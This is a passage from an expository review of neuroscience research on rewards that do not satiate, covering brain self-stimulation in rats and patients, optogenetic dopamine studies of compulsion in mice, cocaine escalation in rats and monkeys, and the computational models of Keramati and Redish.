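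Rossi and Stutz tested whether the current itself quenches thirst. They first trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever for water. For the next four days the rats could press for water or for stimulation, and the researchers recorded on tape exactly when each rat stimulated itself. After the rats had recovered, only the water lever worked, and the researchers used the tapes to deliver the same current in the same pattern without a lever press. This had no significant effect on drinking, though it should have reduced drinking as much as before if the current quenched thirst. Two weeks later the researchers repeated the procedure with food, and the current delivered this way did not reduce eating either.

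The same eight rats that neglected water for stimulation also neglected food, and the other eight neglected neither. The current is unlikely to have mimicked both a meal and a drink in exactly the same animals. Rossi and Stutz also checked whether their electrodes were in circuits for hunger or thirst by stimulating the rats for 30 seconds at a time with food, water and wooden blocks nearby. No rat ate, drank or gnawed.

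The simpler explanation is that those eight rats preferred the current. They had pressed for it faster than the other rats even before they had to give anything up. Rossi and Stutz admit that they couldn't separate the strength of the reward from its location, because nobody had found a site outside these regions where rats would press as fast.

### Past the point where fullness counts

The rats' preference for brain stimulation doesn't fade as they get more of it, though even a strong preference could. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, at Concordia University, ran the experiments that best explain why it persists.

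Conover and Shizgal's rats had one tube that squirted sugar solution into the mouth and another that led out of the stomach. When the stomach tube was open, most of what they swallowed drained away. The rats chose between a train of electrical pulses alone and the same pulses with a squirt of sugar. With the tube open, they preferred the combination throughout. With the tube closed, they took in about 30 ml in half an hour, which Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, describe as a very large meal. By the end, the preference for the combination had disappeared, and two rats preferred the pulses alone. But the rats worked about as hard for the pulses alone after the meal as before it. In *Differential Effects of Postingestive Feedback on the Reward Value of Sucrose* (1994), Conover and Shizgal report a second experiment that ruled out the possibility that the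 full stomach was simply acting as a punishment for choosing sugar.

They found the same pattern when they increased a need. A drug that depleted the rats' sodium made salt water much more valuable to them but left the value of the current essentially unchanged.

Rats compare the current with sugar and even add their values together. A rat would give up a moderately strong current for sugar, but not a very strong one. When Shizgal and Conover paired sugar with an equally attractive current, a rival current needed 68 pulses to draw one rat away, compared with 48 when the sugar was offered alone.

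Their explanation is that the brain values a taste in two steps. First, it adjusts the taste's value for the state of the body. This has to happen while the brain can still distinguish sugar from salt, because a shortage of sodium should make salt more attractive but not sugar. Then it converts the result to a common measure of value, which lets the animal compare salt with sugar, or either with anything else. The electrode's signal enters after the first step, so a full stomach can reduce the value of sugar but not the value of the stimulation.

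The current seems to be a real example of the reward without nourishment for which Keramati and Gutkin's model has no stopping point. It differs from saccharin because, on Shizgal and Conover's account, the signal carries no information about energy, so the rat isn't mistaken about its energy stores. Shizgal writes in a later chapter, also called *On the neural computation of utility*, that the rat knows the lever delivers something valuable but can't tell what. This may explain the results that Green and Rachlin report in *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*. When the work required for each reward changed, rats traded food for water less readily than any other pair of rewards, while stimulation was a good substitute for both.

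The account can't hold for every electrode. In one of Olds's rats, hunger tripled the rate of pressing at a current of 10 microamperes and made no difference at other strengths. A castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus pressed when Olds gave it testosterone and stopped, however strong the current, when the hormone wore off. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980) found in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* that satiety weakened self-stimulation in monkeys at sites where neurons responded to food only when the monkeys were hungry. There the electrode probably excites cells at or before the stage where bodily state adjusts value. A large current may also reach cells both before and after that stage, which would explain why hunger has an effect at some currents and not at others.

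Prolonged food shortage has a broader effect. *Curve-shift analysis of self-stimulation in food-restricted rats* (1995) reports that chronic restriction made a given current in the lateral hypothalamus more rewarding. When a rat has to choose between the current and food, hunger should draw it to the food, but as the days go by hunger may also make the current more attractive.

### Why more current eventually stops helping

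A reward that doesn't satiate can still have a maximum strength. The strength of a train of pulses depends on how many neurons it excites and how often they fire. Raising the current excites neurons further from the electrode tip, and raising the pulse frequency makes each neuron fire more often. In Randy Gallistel's counter model, a circuit adds up the impulses regardless of which neurons they came from. If the length of the train is fixed, the reward therefore depends only on the total rate of firing, so a hundred neurons that fire ten times each produce the same reward as twenty that fire fifty times each.

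Gallistel and colleagues measured how reward grows with this total by letting rats divide their time between two levers that delivered rewards at unpredictable moments. Rats tend to divide their time in proportion to how often each lever delivers a reward multiplied by the value of each reward. If a rat spends equal time on a lever that delivers 30 rewards an hour and one that delivers 60, it must value each reward from the first lever twice as much. The researchers repeated this with different strengths of stimulation and plotted the value of a reward against its strength. The curve rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

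Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013), in *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, describe such a curve with the equation

$$I = \frac{F^g}{F^g + F_{hm}^g}$$

Here $I$ is the intensity of the reward as a share of its maximum, $F$ is the pulse frequency, $F_{hm}$ is the frequency that gives half the maximum intensity, and $g$ sets how steep the curve is. For illustration, we can take $F_{hm}$ as 100 pulses a second and $g$ as 4.

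| Pulses per second | Reward, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 94% |
| 300 | 99% |

Going from 50 to 100 pulses makes the reward more than eight times as intense, while going from 200 to 300 adds only about 5%. The reward levels off partly because the neurons can't keep up with more than about 343 pulses a second. That is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Simmons and Gallistel (1994) found that reward also levels off when the current rises, and a higher current activates more neurons that haven't reached their own limit. The bottleneck is probably in the circuit that turns the count into a reward.

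Reward also levels off as trains get longer. Beyond a certain length, rats no longer prefer a longer train to a shorter one of the same strength. A single press can therefore give only so much reward, and a rat that wants more has to press again.

This levelling off shows that a single reward has a maximum size, not that the rat becomes satiated. The curve would have the same shape if the rat had never pressed the lever before, and an animal can still collect the maximum reward 50,000 times.

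Stein and Ray (1959) let rats set the strength of the stimulation. Pressing one lever delivered a train of pulses and raised the current slightly for the next press, while pressing the other delivered an identical train and lowered it. Two rats, tested for six hours and four hours, switched between the levers often enough to keep the current within fairly narrow bounds. Because the growth curve is flat at the top, they had little reason to go higher. They may also have avoided higher currents because a stronger current can spread to neurons whose activity is aversive or force the animal to move. They did not stop pressing, however, and showed no sign of preferring a particular number of trains.

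### What a rat will pay

The number of presses required also limits how much stimulation a rat takes. When each food pellet takes more presses, a rat that can't get food anywhere else presses more and largely maintains its intake. Economists call this inelastic demand. Shizgal cites an experiment by Hursh and Natelson (1981) in which demand for food was highly inelastic under these conditions but demand for stimulation was highly elastic, meaning that the rats took much less of it when it required more presses.

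Breton and colleagues made the price a matter of time. Their rats had to hold a lever down for a set number of seconds to earn each train, and could groom, rest or explore if they preferred. Leaving out the small adjustments for the least and most time a rat ever spends working, the model gives the share of its time that it works as

$$\frac{I^a}{I^a + (P/P_e)^a}$$

where $P$ is the price, $P_e$ is the price at which the rat works half the time for the most intense reward, and $a$ sets how sharply it responds. If $a$ is 2, doubling the price from $P_e$ cuts its working time from a half to a fifth. Halving the reward does the same. A rat that never tires of the current will still go and groom itself if the current costs too much.

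This result can be reconciled with the electrified grid, where rats tolerated more shock for stimulation than for food. Olds compared the current with one day's hunger, whereas Hursh and Natelson's rats had to earn all their food in the experiment. Rats defend a food supply they depend on, while the current is more like a luxury that is very hard to resist when it takes little effort to get. In the starvation experiments it took very little effort, because each press immediately delivered a train of stimulation.

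Rats find brain stimulation harder to resist when they have just had some. Deutsch, Adams and Metzner (1964) and later Wasserman, Gomita and Gallistel (1982) gave thirsty rats a choice between stimulation and water. The rats chose stimulation if they had received some for free shortly beforehand, and water if they had not. Shizgal argues that the free stimulation makes rats expect more, since it has no such effect on rats that have learned that no more is coming. This fits the behavior of the first lever-pressing rat, which pressed about seven times after the current went off and then fell asleep. But recent stimulation doesn't fully explain why rats want the current, because Olds's rats hurried through the maze to reach it on their first run of the day, before they had received any that day.

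### Self-stimulation on the four tests

Self-stimulation passes the first test at many hypothalamic sites, where the reward doesn't satiate. After the 26-hour session, the rat slept and then returned to the same rate, which suggests that it had stopped from exhaustion. The reward does satiate at telencephalic sites, so the lack of satiation depends on which circuit is stimulated.

Rats stimulated themselves at the same rate for months when the current was constant, and Stein and Ray's rats held the current steady when they could have raised it. Self-stimulation therefore does not pass the test for a rising target. It is also not a case of pursuing an unlimited means to a limited end, because rats want the current for itself and cannot store it for later.

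Whether there is an upper limit on what the rat wants depends on whether we count current or trains. The rat wants only a limited amount of current in each train, but no experiment has found a number of trains after which a rested rat with a good hypothalamic electrode refuses another that takes little work to get. If we count trains, the rat also passes the last test, for the same reason that it passes the first.

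How much self-stimulation displaces eating and drinking varies far more than the lack of satiation does. Eight of Rossi and Stutz's rats gave up nearly all their food and water during half-hour sessions, while Valenstein and Beer's rat pressed its lever 841,000 times and was still alive on the twentieth day. A thirsty rat that would ignore water just after a burst of free current may go straight to it without the burst.

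## Dopamine stimulation in mice and electrodes in patients

An electrode excites whatever neurons lie near its tip, so Olds could not tell from his rats which cells made the current rewarding. In optogenetics, experimenters use a virus to make one kind of neuron produce a light-sensitive protein, then run an optical fibre to those neurons. Pulses of light make them fire without directly stimulating their neighbours.

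In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015), Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues used this method on dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of mice. All addictive drugs raise dopamine, but each also has other effects, so the researchers tested whether exciting dopamine neurons was enough to produce addiction-like behaviour. They found that it was enough in many of the mice.

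### Pressing on despite a shock

The mice pressed a lever for 15 seconds of pulsed laser light. All of them learned to do this and soon earned the maximum of 80 rewards in less than an hour. A month after their last session, mice still pressed the lever for the flashing cue that had accompanied the reward, even though the laser was off.

The researchers then paired every third reward with a half-second shock to the feet, signaled by a new cue. Over four sessions, some of the 34 mice stopped pressing and others kept taking nearly as much stimulation as before. Only one mouse fell in between. Other mice took the same test with cocaine or sugar solution as the reward.

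| Reward | Mice tested | Persevered despite the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Light on dopamine neurons | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Sugar solution | 13 | 0 |

The sugar result is less informative than it looks because the researchers had chosen a shock strong enough to stop mice pressing for sugar. Those mice also had unlimited food, and hungry mice might have tolerated more shock. The comparison with cocaine is fairer. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that direct stimulation of dopamine neurons may be more addictive than any drug.

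Among the mice that worked for light, the future perseverers and the future quitters had pressed equally often before the shocks began and had reached the maximum equally fast. They also gave up at about the same point when each reward took more presses than the last. The perseverers were less deterred by shocks, but they didn't seem to want the stimulation more than the quitters did.

### What separated the two groups

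Pascoli and colleagues found that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps animals weigh options, were more excitable in mice that persevered. Mice that had received the same number of shocks without choosing them showed no such change, so the shocks alone didn't cause it. These recordings came from only two mice per group, but the researchers also tested the region's role directly by engineering the orbitofrontal neurons of 16 other mice so that a drug would make them less active. With the drug, 5 of the 16 mice persevered, and after a six-day break, without the drug, 14 did. Every mouse had the drug first, so experience with the shocks may explain part of the rise, but 5 of 16 is well below the 23 of 34 that persevered in the original group.

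In 2018 the same laboratory reported a larger experiment, with 109 mice, that traced the difference to the connection from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, a deeper region involved in choosing actions and forming habits. This connection was stronger in mice that persevered. Across 16 mice, its strength correlated at 0.84 with how much stimulation they kept taking when it brought shocks. Mice that had given up started pressing compulsively when the experimenters strengthened the connection, and weakening it in mice that had persevered had the opposite effect. The connection therefore helps cause the behaviour, and the change is reversible.

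Harada, Pascoli and colleagues (2021), in *Corticostriatal Activity Driving Compulsive Reward Seeking*, found a similar split when they punished mice for seeking the reward instead of for receiving it. Mice had to press one lever for about a minute before a second lever, which delivered the stimulation, appeared. In 30% of trials, the last press of the search brought a shock. Fifty of 80 mice persevered. Again, these mice had a stronger connection from the orbitofrontal cortex to the central part of the dorsal striatum than the other mice did, but the connections from two other cortical regions to neighbouring parts of the striatum were no different.

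Every mouse received the same reward, so its strength can't explain why some pursued it compulsively and others in a limited way. The mice that stopped did so because of the penalty, not because they had had enough. A change in one neural connection could remove that restraint without making the reward better.

The change was probably at least partly learned. During training, perseverers developed a habit of pressing uselessly in the five seconds before the light came on. Harada and colleagues also found that activity in the central striatum was higher in future perseverers before they received any shocks. The difference therefore began before the punishment, but these experiments don't establish whether it began before the training.

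### Electrical reward without a dopamine stage

These results might suggest that every reward works by exciting dopamine neurons. For decades, the leading account of electrical self-stimulation was that the current is rewarding because it excites dopamine neurons indirectly, through other fibres in the medial forebrain bundle.

Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*, tested this account with rats that worked for light on their dopamine neurons. As in the earlier experiments with electric current, they measured how the time a rat spent working depended on the strength of the stimulation and the amount of work required to earn it. They then gave the rats a drug that keeps released dopamine active for longer. The rats responded to weaker stimulation and kept working when more work was required. In an earlier study of rats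 working for electric current, the same drug had changed only how much work they would do for the stimulation.

If the current worked by exciting dopamine neurons, the drug should have had the same two effects in both experiments. If the drug changes the strength of stimulation a rat needs, it acts before the brain converts the neurons' firing into a reward of a certain size. If it changes only how much work the rat will do for the stimulation, it acts after that conversion. Dopamine neurons can't be both before and after the same step in a single chain, so Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues propose two routes, one through dopamine neurons and one through other fibres, which converge before the rat decides what to do.

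This is an inference from behaviour and a mathematical model; nobody observed the signals converging. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) describes an older observation that fits it. Dopamine fibres in the bundle are thin and hard to excite with current, while the fibres responsible for the reward are much easier to excite. Dopamine still matters to electrical reward, because drugs that block it weaken self-stimulation and at high doses abolish it. Exciting dopamine neurons is enough to make an animal work, but an animal may also work for a signal that influences its decisions by another route. If a patient finds stimulation from an electrode compelling, that is therefore poor evidence about dopamine in particular.

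### Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, was the first to report self-stimulation in people, in the early 1960s. His best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy who had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) describe using electrodes in his septal area to try to change his sexual orientation. As part of the attempt, they arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part.

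In three-hour sessions with a button, B-19 stimulated his septal area 1,200 times in one, 1,500 in another and 900 in a third. The highest count is about one press every seven seconds. He reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth" and protested each time the researchers took the device away. Olds's rat with a septal electrode stopped at about 1,000 presses in a day. B-19 went well past that, but Heath ended the sessions, so we don't know when B-19 would have stopped.

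Another of Heath's patients, a man with narcolepsy, spent 17 weeks carrying a stimulator that counted how often he used each electrode. He used one in the septal region most. In *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, José Delgado, another pioneer of brain stimulation, writes that stimulation there made the man feel "good", as if he were approaching an orgasm, but that he could never reach one and often felt impatient and anxious. It also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a reason to press other than pleasure.

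Heath's work would not be acceptable now, and some of it had aims beyond treating patients. In a 1963 experiment, his group gave a man with electrodes in eight brain structures a lever and a button, then changed which electrodes they controlled. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* uses this as its clear example of mind control. Heath also tested a "brainwashing" drug for the CIA, including on a prisoner, according to The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains*. This context also affects the evidence, because B-19 was describing his pleasure to the people who controlled his access to the button and whose treatment depended on his feeling it.

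### Patients with implanted stimulators

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes the most extreme case, a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode implanted to treat chronic pain. The electrode was in her right thalamus, which relays sensation to the cortex. She could adjust the current herself and soon found that it produced erotic sensations. She kept the stimulator at 75% of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength, according to the passage reproduced in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). The bursts never brought her to orgasm, and she continued despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat.

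At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, then demanded it back soon after. Over two years of compulsive use, she also had anxiety attacks, drank excessive amounts of water and was almost completely inactive.

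A 33-year-old German man responded to stimulation very differently. He had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and surgeons had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives many dopamine fibres. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* reports his ratings.

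| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | About normal | About normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man said, "It's like being high on drugs." They settled on 3 volts, partly to save the battery. The next day he asked for more, because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, arguing that constant rapture might not be healthy and that people need room for their moods to rise and fall. The man accepted this and went home, but soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

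In their 2012 paper on the case, Synofzik and two colleagues argued that a patient's request does not oblige doctors to increase stimulation beyond therapeutic levels. They did not object in principle to using stimulation to make healthy people happier, but thought the lack of proven benefit, the risks and the cost counted against it for now.

### Did they want it more than they liked it?

Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, argues in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that the brain produces wanting and liking separately. Wanting depends on large, robust circuits that include the dopamine system, while liking depends on a few small, fragile sites. On this view, wanting can grow while liking stays the same. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, which defends the theory as applied to drugs, stresses that liking does not have to fall.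 A patient who enjoys stimulation therefore still fits the theory if the wanting is out of proportion to the enjoyment. This is hard to judge because nobody has a scale for comparing the two in one person.

The German man's wanting and liking seem to have matched. He rated 4 volts as high as the scale allowed, found 5 too much, and asked for a little more than the 3 he had. B-19 also reported pleasure from the stimulation he fought to keep. Heath's 1963 report on two other patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, is better evidence for a gap between wanting and liking, since it concludes that patients will press at high rates "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". But those reasons can include relieving a symptom or trying to complete a sensation that never quite arrives, neither of which is wanting for its own sake.

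The woman with the thalamic electrode comes closest to wanting something without enjoying it. Berridge, quoted in a blog post called *The Erotic Button*, sees "a massive explanatory gap" between her "not-very-pleasant experience" and her desire to repeat it. Yet Portenoy and colleagues called her response pleasurable. Her pleas to have the stimulator taken away show that she disapproved of wanting the stimulation, but she could still have enjoyed it, just as people can enjoy a cigarette while wishing they didn't smoke.

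Berridge's animal work separates wanting from liking more clearly. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, put rats in a chamber with an electrified rod. In some rats, they stimulated dopamine-responsive neurons in the amygdala whenever the rat came within 2 cm of the rod. The other rats touched the rod a few times, kicked bedding over it and then kept away. The stimulated rats touched it about 14 times a session and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Some of these rats would not work for the stimulation alone, yet they touched the rod nearly as often as those that would. The stimulation may have dulled the pain, but that would not explain why the stimulated rats climbed the barrier.

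When the researchers switched off the laser, contacts fell to less than 15% of their previous level, and they rose again when it came back on. The attraction depended on brain activity at that moment, unlike the lasting change in Pascoli's mice. The experiment shows that an animal can pursue something harmful without any sign of enjoying it. This makes Berridge's reading of the woman's case more plausible but cannot confirm it.

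The human cases are also a biased sample, because doctors publish a report when a patient can't stop self-stimulating but rarely when a patient finds the stimulation dull. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer's group has stimulated the medial forebrain bundle in people with depression. He told the science writer Lone Frank, whose book is the source of the Nautilus article, that the group had never seen hypomania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He said the worst effect of too much current was a tingling feeling, like having drunk too much coffee. The woman had a history of alcohol abuse, according to *The Erotic Button*. We can learn from a few cases that compulsive self-stimulation happens in people, but not how often it happens or which electrodes would cause it in somebody else.

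### Cost, satiation and rising demand

A mouse that endures a shock for the next reward might still refuse a stronger shock or lose interest after enough rewards, so enduring a shock is not one of the four tests for unbounded pursuit. Most of Pascoli's sessions capped the number of rewards, so they could not show whether the reward satiates. In one experiment without a cap, mice took about 85 rewards in 45 minutes, but only about 30 after a large dose of cocaine. Pascoli and colleagues think that a mouse presses again when its dopamine falls below some level, and cocaine keeps dopamine high. If so, each reward satisfies the mouse only briefly, and nothing in the mechanism would end the repeated pressing.

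The woman's tampering is the only sign of a rising target. She may have wanted a stronger and stronger sensation, or she may have needed more current to get the same one. *The Erotic Button* reports that an earlier electrode had stopped relieving her pain after six months, so the second explanation is at least as likely. The German man also asked for more, but he had already found a voltage that was too high.

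None of these patients was using stimulation as an unlimited means to a limited end, and the reports don't establish that what they wanted had no upper limit. The woman's case does show stimulation severely displacing other activities, although she could eat, wash and see her family whenever she chose. The mice had the lever for at most two hours a day, so we don't know what the perseverers would have given up for stimulation.

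## Drug taking by rats and monkeys

Some experiments have let animals inject themselves with drugs for far longer than two hours a day, sometimes until the animals died. In 1985, Bozarth and Wise reported on rats that had unlimited access to intravenous heroin or cocaine for 30 days. Ninety percent of the rats on cocaine died, compared with 36% of those on heroin. The heroin rats took the drug steadily, kept grooming and maintained their weight, while the cocaine rats took it erratically, stopped grooming and lost up to 47% of their weight.

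Those rats had little else to do. *Effects of increasing the magnitude of an alternative reinforcer on drug choice* (Nader and Woolverton, 1991) describes a 1978 experiment in which Aigner and Balster gave rhesus monkeys an alternative. Every 15 minutes, day and night, a monkey could choose between 5 g of food and an injection of 0.3 mg of cocaine per kilogram of body weight. The monkeys chose cocaine almost every time, even as they got hungrier. After eight days they had lost 6 to 10% of their weight, and the researchers stopped the experiment because they feared for the animals' health.

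The monkeys could have had both food and cocaine. Nader and Woolverton's own monkeys got 100 to 120 g of food a day, which would have taken 20 to 24 of the 96 choices and left the rest for cocaine. The monkeys' neglect of food is more striking than that of the rats that starved themselves for brain stimulation, because those rats had at most an hour a day to eat. But cocaine suppresses appetite, so the monkeys may have felt less hungry than their weight suggests.

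### Holding a level

Rats that get cocaine for only an hour or so a day start with a quick burst of injections, then inject at regular intervals, and they take about the same amount each day. If the dose per injection doubles, they inject about half as often.

Rats and monkeys that take drugs seem to be keeping something in the brain at a steady level. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that it is dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, or its effect on neurons there. A rat is likely to take another dose when its dopamine has fallen a certain amount below the level it has been maintaining, and unlikely to take one while dopamine is above that level. Rats take cocaine faster when given drugs that weaken dopamine signalling in the accumbens, and more slowly when given drugs that strengthen it. Nobody has found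 a comparable stopping point for electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus.

Before 1998, rats in these experiments typically had access to the drug for three hours a day or less, because stable intake made the effects of cocaine easier to study, according to *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*. Serge Ahmed and George Koob then trained two groups of rats in one-hour sessions and extended the sessions to six hours for one of the groups. Intake stayed low and stable in the short-access group and rose over the days in the long-access group. In *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation* (1999), they reported that the long-access rats eventually took 200% more than the other group in the first hour alone, so the extra time alone did not explain the rise.

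This lasting rise in drug taking after long daily access is called escalation. After 22 sessions, Ahmed and Koob tested both groups with four different doses. Each group took a roughly constant amount of cocaine whatever the dose, but the long-access rats took nearly twice as much as the other group. Because the long-access rats were still regulating their intake, but around a higher level, Ahmed and Koob described the change as a shift in the setpoint. When the researchers cut these rats' access back to an hour a day, their intake fell very slowly and was still elevated two months later.

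Escalated rats maintain considerably more dopamine than before, so they are not taking more doses only because they have developed tolerance and each dose releases less dopamine. Keramati and colleagues suggest that the neurons on which dopamine acts have become less active, and that the rat raises its dopamine to compensate. In that case, the setpoint for dopamine rises while the setpoint for the neurons' activity may stay the same.

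Ahmed (2012), in *The Science of Making Drug-Addicted Animals*, estimates that escalation occurs in about 70% of rats with long access and 12% of rats with short access. Other laboratories have found it with heroin and methamphetamine, but not convincingly with nicotine. Long-access rats run faster towards a place where they will get cocaine and are more likely to keep seeking it when a danger signal is present. They also worked harder for each dose in several experiments, though at least four studies found no difference.

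### A setpoint that moves

Keramati and colleagues turned this account into a version of the drive model from the first section. In their version, cocaine raises an internal variable that starts below its setpoint. A rat that starts the day without cocaine injects quickly until the variable reaches the setpoint, then just often enough to keep it nearby.

Suppose the setpoint is 100 units, each injection adds 20 units and the body clears 2% of whatever is present each minute. To stay near 100, the rat has to replace about 120 units an hour, which takes six injections. If each injection adds 40 units, three are enough. At a setpoint of 200, the body clears twice as much, so the rat needs twice as many injections of either size. This matches Ahmed and Koob's findings that total intake was constant across doses and higher after escalation.

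The setpoint itself changes more slowly. Each injection raises it a little, and time without the drug lowers it towards its original value. Whether a rat escalates therefore depends on how much of the day it has left to recover. In the simulations by Keramati and colleagues, the two effects cancel when the rat has three hours a day with the drug. The same happens if the setpoint rises by 1.4 units per hour of access and falls by 0.2 units per hour without it:

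| Daily access | Rise during access | Possible fall during the rest of the day | Daily change from the original setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 | 4.6 | None |
| 3 hours | 4.2 | 4.2 | None |
| 6 hours | 8.4 | 3.6 | +4.8 |
| 12 hours | 16.8 | 2.4 | +14.4 |

The first row shows no change because the setpoint cannot fall below its original value. With six hours a day, the setpoint would double in three weeks. Experiments by Wee, Specio and Koob support the general pattern. They found that rats escalated only when sessions reached a minimum length, and that longer sessions beyond that made escalation faster. The model also predicts that three hours a day would keep an escalated rat at its high level but would not cause escalation in a rat that had not yet escalated.

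The rat is now regulating around a setpoint of 200, so without cocaine it is twice as far from its setpoint as it was at the beginning. Each injection relieves some of that deficit but also raises the setpoint, which makes the next deficit larger.

A raised setpoint can also explain some behaviour that looks compulsive. Ahmed gave long-access and short-access rats a shock with each cocaine injection for one 45-minute session, and both groups cut their intake sharply. When the shocks stopped, the long-access rats returned to their old rate within a session, while the short-access rats were still taking less after three. In the model, the shock is a fixed penalty. A rat with a raised setpoint occasionally needs cocaine badly enough to risk a shock, and so finds out that the shocks have stopped, while a rat with a normal setpoint may never try. Pascoli's mice, which kept pressing while the shocks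 continued, seem to have had a different problem, because a change in their brains weakened the effect of punishment.

Relapse involves learning as well as need. Mihindou and colleagues took rats with a long history of six-hour cocaine sessions and disconnected the lever. The rats stopped pressing, but a free injection of cocaine started them again, much as a free burst of current draws a rat back to brain stimulation. Keramati and colleagues explain this by assuming that rats can tell whether they are under the influence of cocaine. On that assumption, the rats had learned that the lever did nothing only while sober, so they still expected it to work after a free dose. Pressing peaked five to ten minutes after the largest free dose, as expected if the dose had taken the rats past their setpoint.

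After ten days of this procedure, free injections no longer had much effect. The simulated rats had stopped expecting cocaine from the lever, but their setpoints were still high. The model therefore predicts that rats that regain access to the drug will return to their escalated intake within one six-hour session. A treatment that removes the urge to respond to a first dose may do little to reduce how much the animal takes afterwards.

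Keramati and colleagues tested another prediction on 21 rats by cutting the dose from 1 mg to 0.125 mg halfway through a two-hour session, without warning. Earlier models assumed that a rat takes a dose as soon as its level drops to a threshold, so it should inject more often from then on. In the new model, the rat lets its level swing above and below the setpoint. It is therefore already below the setpoint when it takes the first weak dose, and should inject faster at first to catch up. As the new model predicted, the rats' first two gaps between injections after the change were significantly shorter than the later ones.

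The model does not easily explain why rats start taking cocaine, however. If a rat has no deficit before it first tries cocaine, the model gives the drug no value, yet most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine at a sufficient dose. Keramati and colleagues suspect that bare cages leave rats understimulated. They cite the Rat Park experiment, in which rats living in a large colony with plenty to do drank much less morphine than rats kept alone. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that they have no objective measure of the deficit apart from drug taking. The evidence would be stronger if somebody could measure the deficit first and then predict which rats would take the drug.

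### A value that never settles

Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), leaves bodily need out and models what a drug does to learning. In the kind of learning he starts from, an animal assigns each situation a value, which is the reward it expects from there on. When it moves from one situation, $S_k$, to another, $S_l$, it compares what it got with what it expected:

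$$\delta = \gamma^{d}\,[R(S_l) + V(S_l)] - V(S_k)$$

Here $R$ is the reward on arrival, $V$ is the learned value of a situation, and $\gamma^{d}$ reduces the value of rewards that come after a delay $d$. The difference, $\delta$, is the prediction error, and many neuroscientists think that brief bursts of dopamine signal it. The animal then corrects the value of the first situation by a fraction $\eta$ of the error:

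$$V(S_k) \leftarrow V(S_k) + \eta\,\delta$$

If a press always brings a reward of 1 straight away and nothing afterwards, the value of the lever rises until it reaches 1. The error is then zero and learning stops.

Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not the animal expected it. Redish represents this with an extra signal, $D$, which learning cannot cancel:

$$\delta = \max\{\gamma^{d}\,[R(S_l) + V(S_l)] - V(S_k) + D(S_l),\ D(S_l)\}$$

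The second term in the braces keeps the value growing because it stops the error from ever falling below $D$. However highly the animal already values the lever, each dose is still better than expected. If Redish had simply added $D$ to the error, the animal would have treated the dose as a slightly larger reward, and the value would have settled at $1 + D$.

In some of his simulations, Redish used a reward of 1 and an extra signal of only 0.025. If we add a learning rate of 0.1 and ignore delays, the value of the lever develops like this:

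| Rewards received | Value with a natural reward | Value with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 25.91 |

At first the two rewards are almost indistinguishable. From about the 36th dose onwards, each dose adds 0.0025 to the value of the drug, so another 400 doses add as much as the value of the natural reward. The animal becomes increasingly likely to choose the drug without enjoying it any more. It may still choose a large enough alternative, but the alternative has to be larger the more doses the animal has taken.

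Redish thinks values in a real brain are highly unlikely to grow without bound, because the brain compensates for repeated doses. When he made each dose 1% less effective than the one before, the simulated animals behaved similarly but the values stayed finite. So the equation is better read as an account of how a drug can become overvalued than as evidence that a brain can value anything infinitely.

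The growing value also differs from a growing appetite, because it affects what the animal chooses, while escalation is an increase in how much it takes. Redish says he did not model the regulation of drug levels. Keramati and colleagues argue that slowly learned values couldn't produce the regular spacing of doses. A rat that relied on them would keep pressing after passing its setpoint, until it learned that the drug had become unpleasant, and would then stay away for too long.

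| | Keramati and colleagues | Redish |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The setpoint rises when access is too long for daily recovery | The drug wins more choices with experience |
| Relapse | Intake quickly returns to a high level because the setpoint is still raised | Value fades without the drug, so relapse needs a further explanation |
| Blocking | Nothing in the model prevents it | It should not occur |

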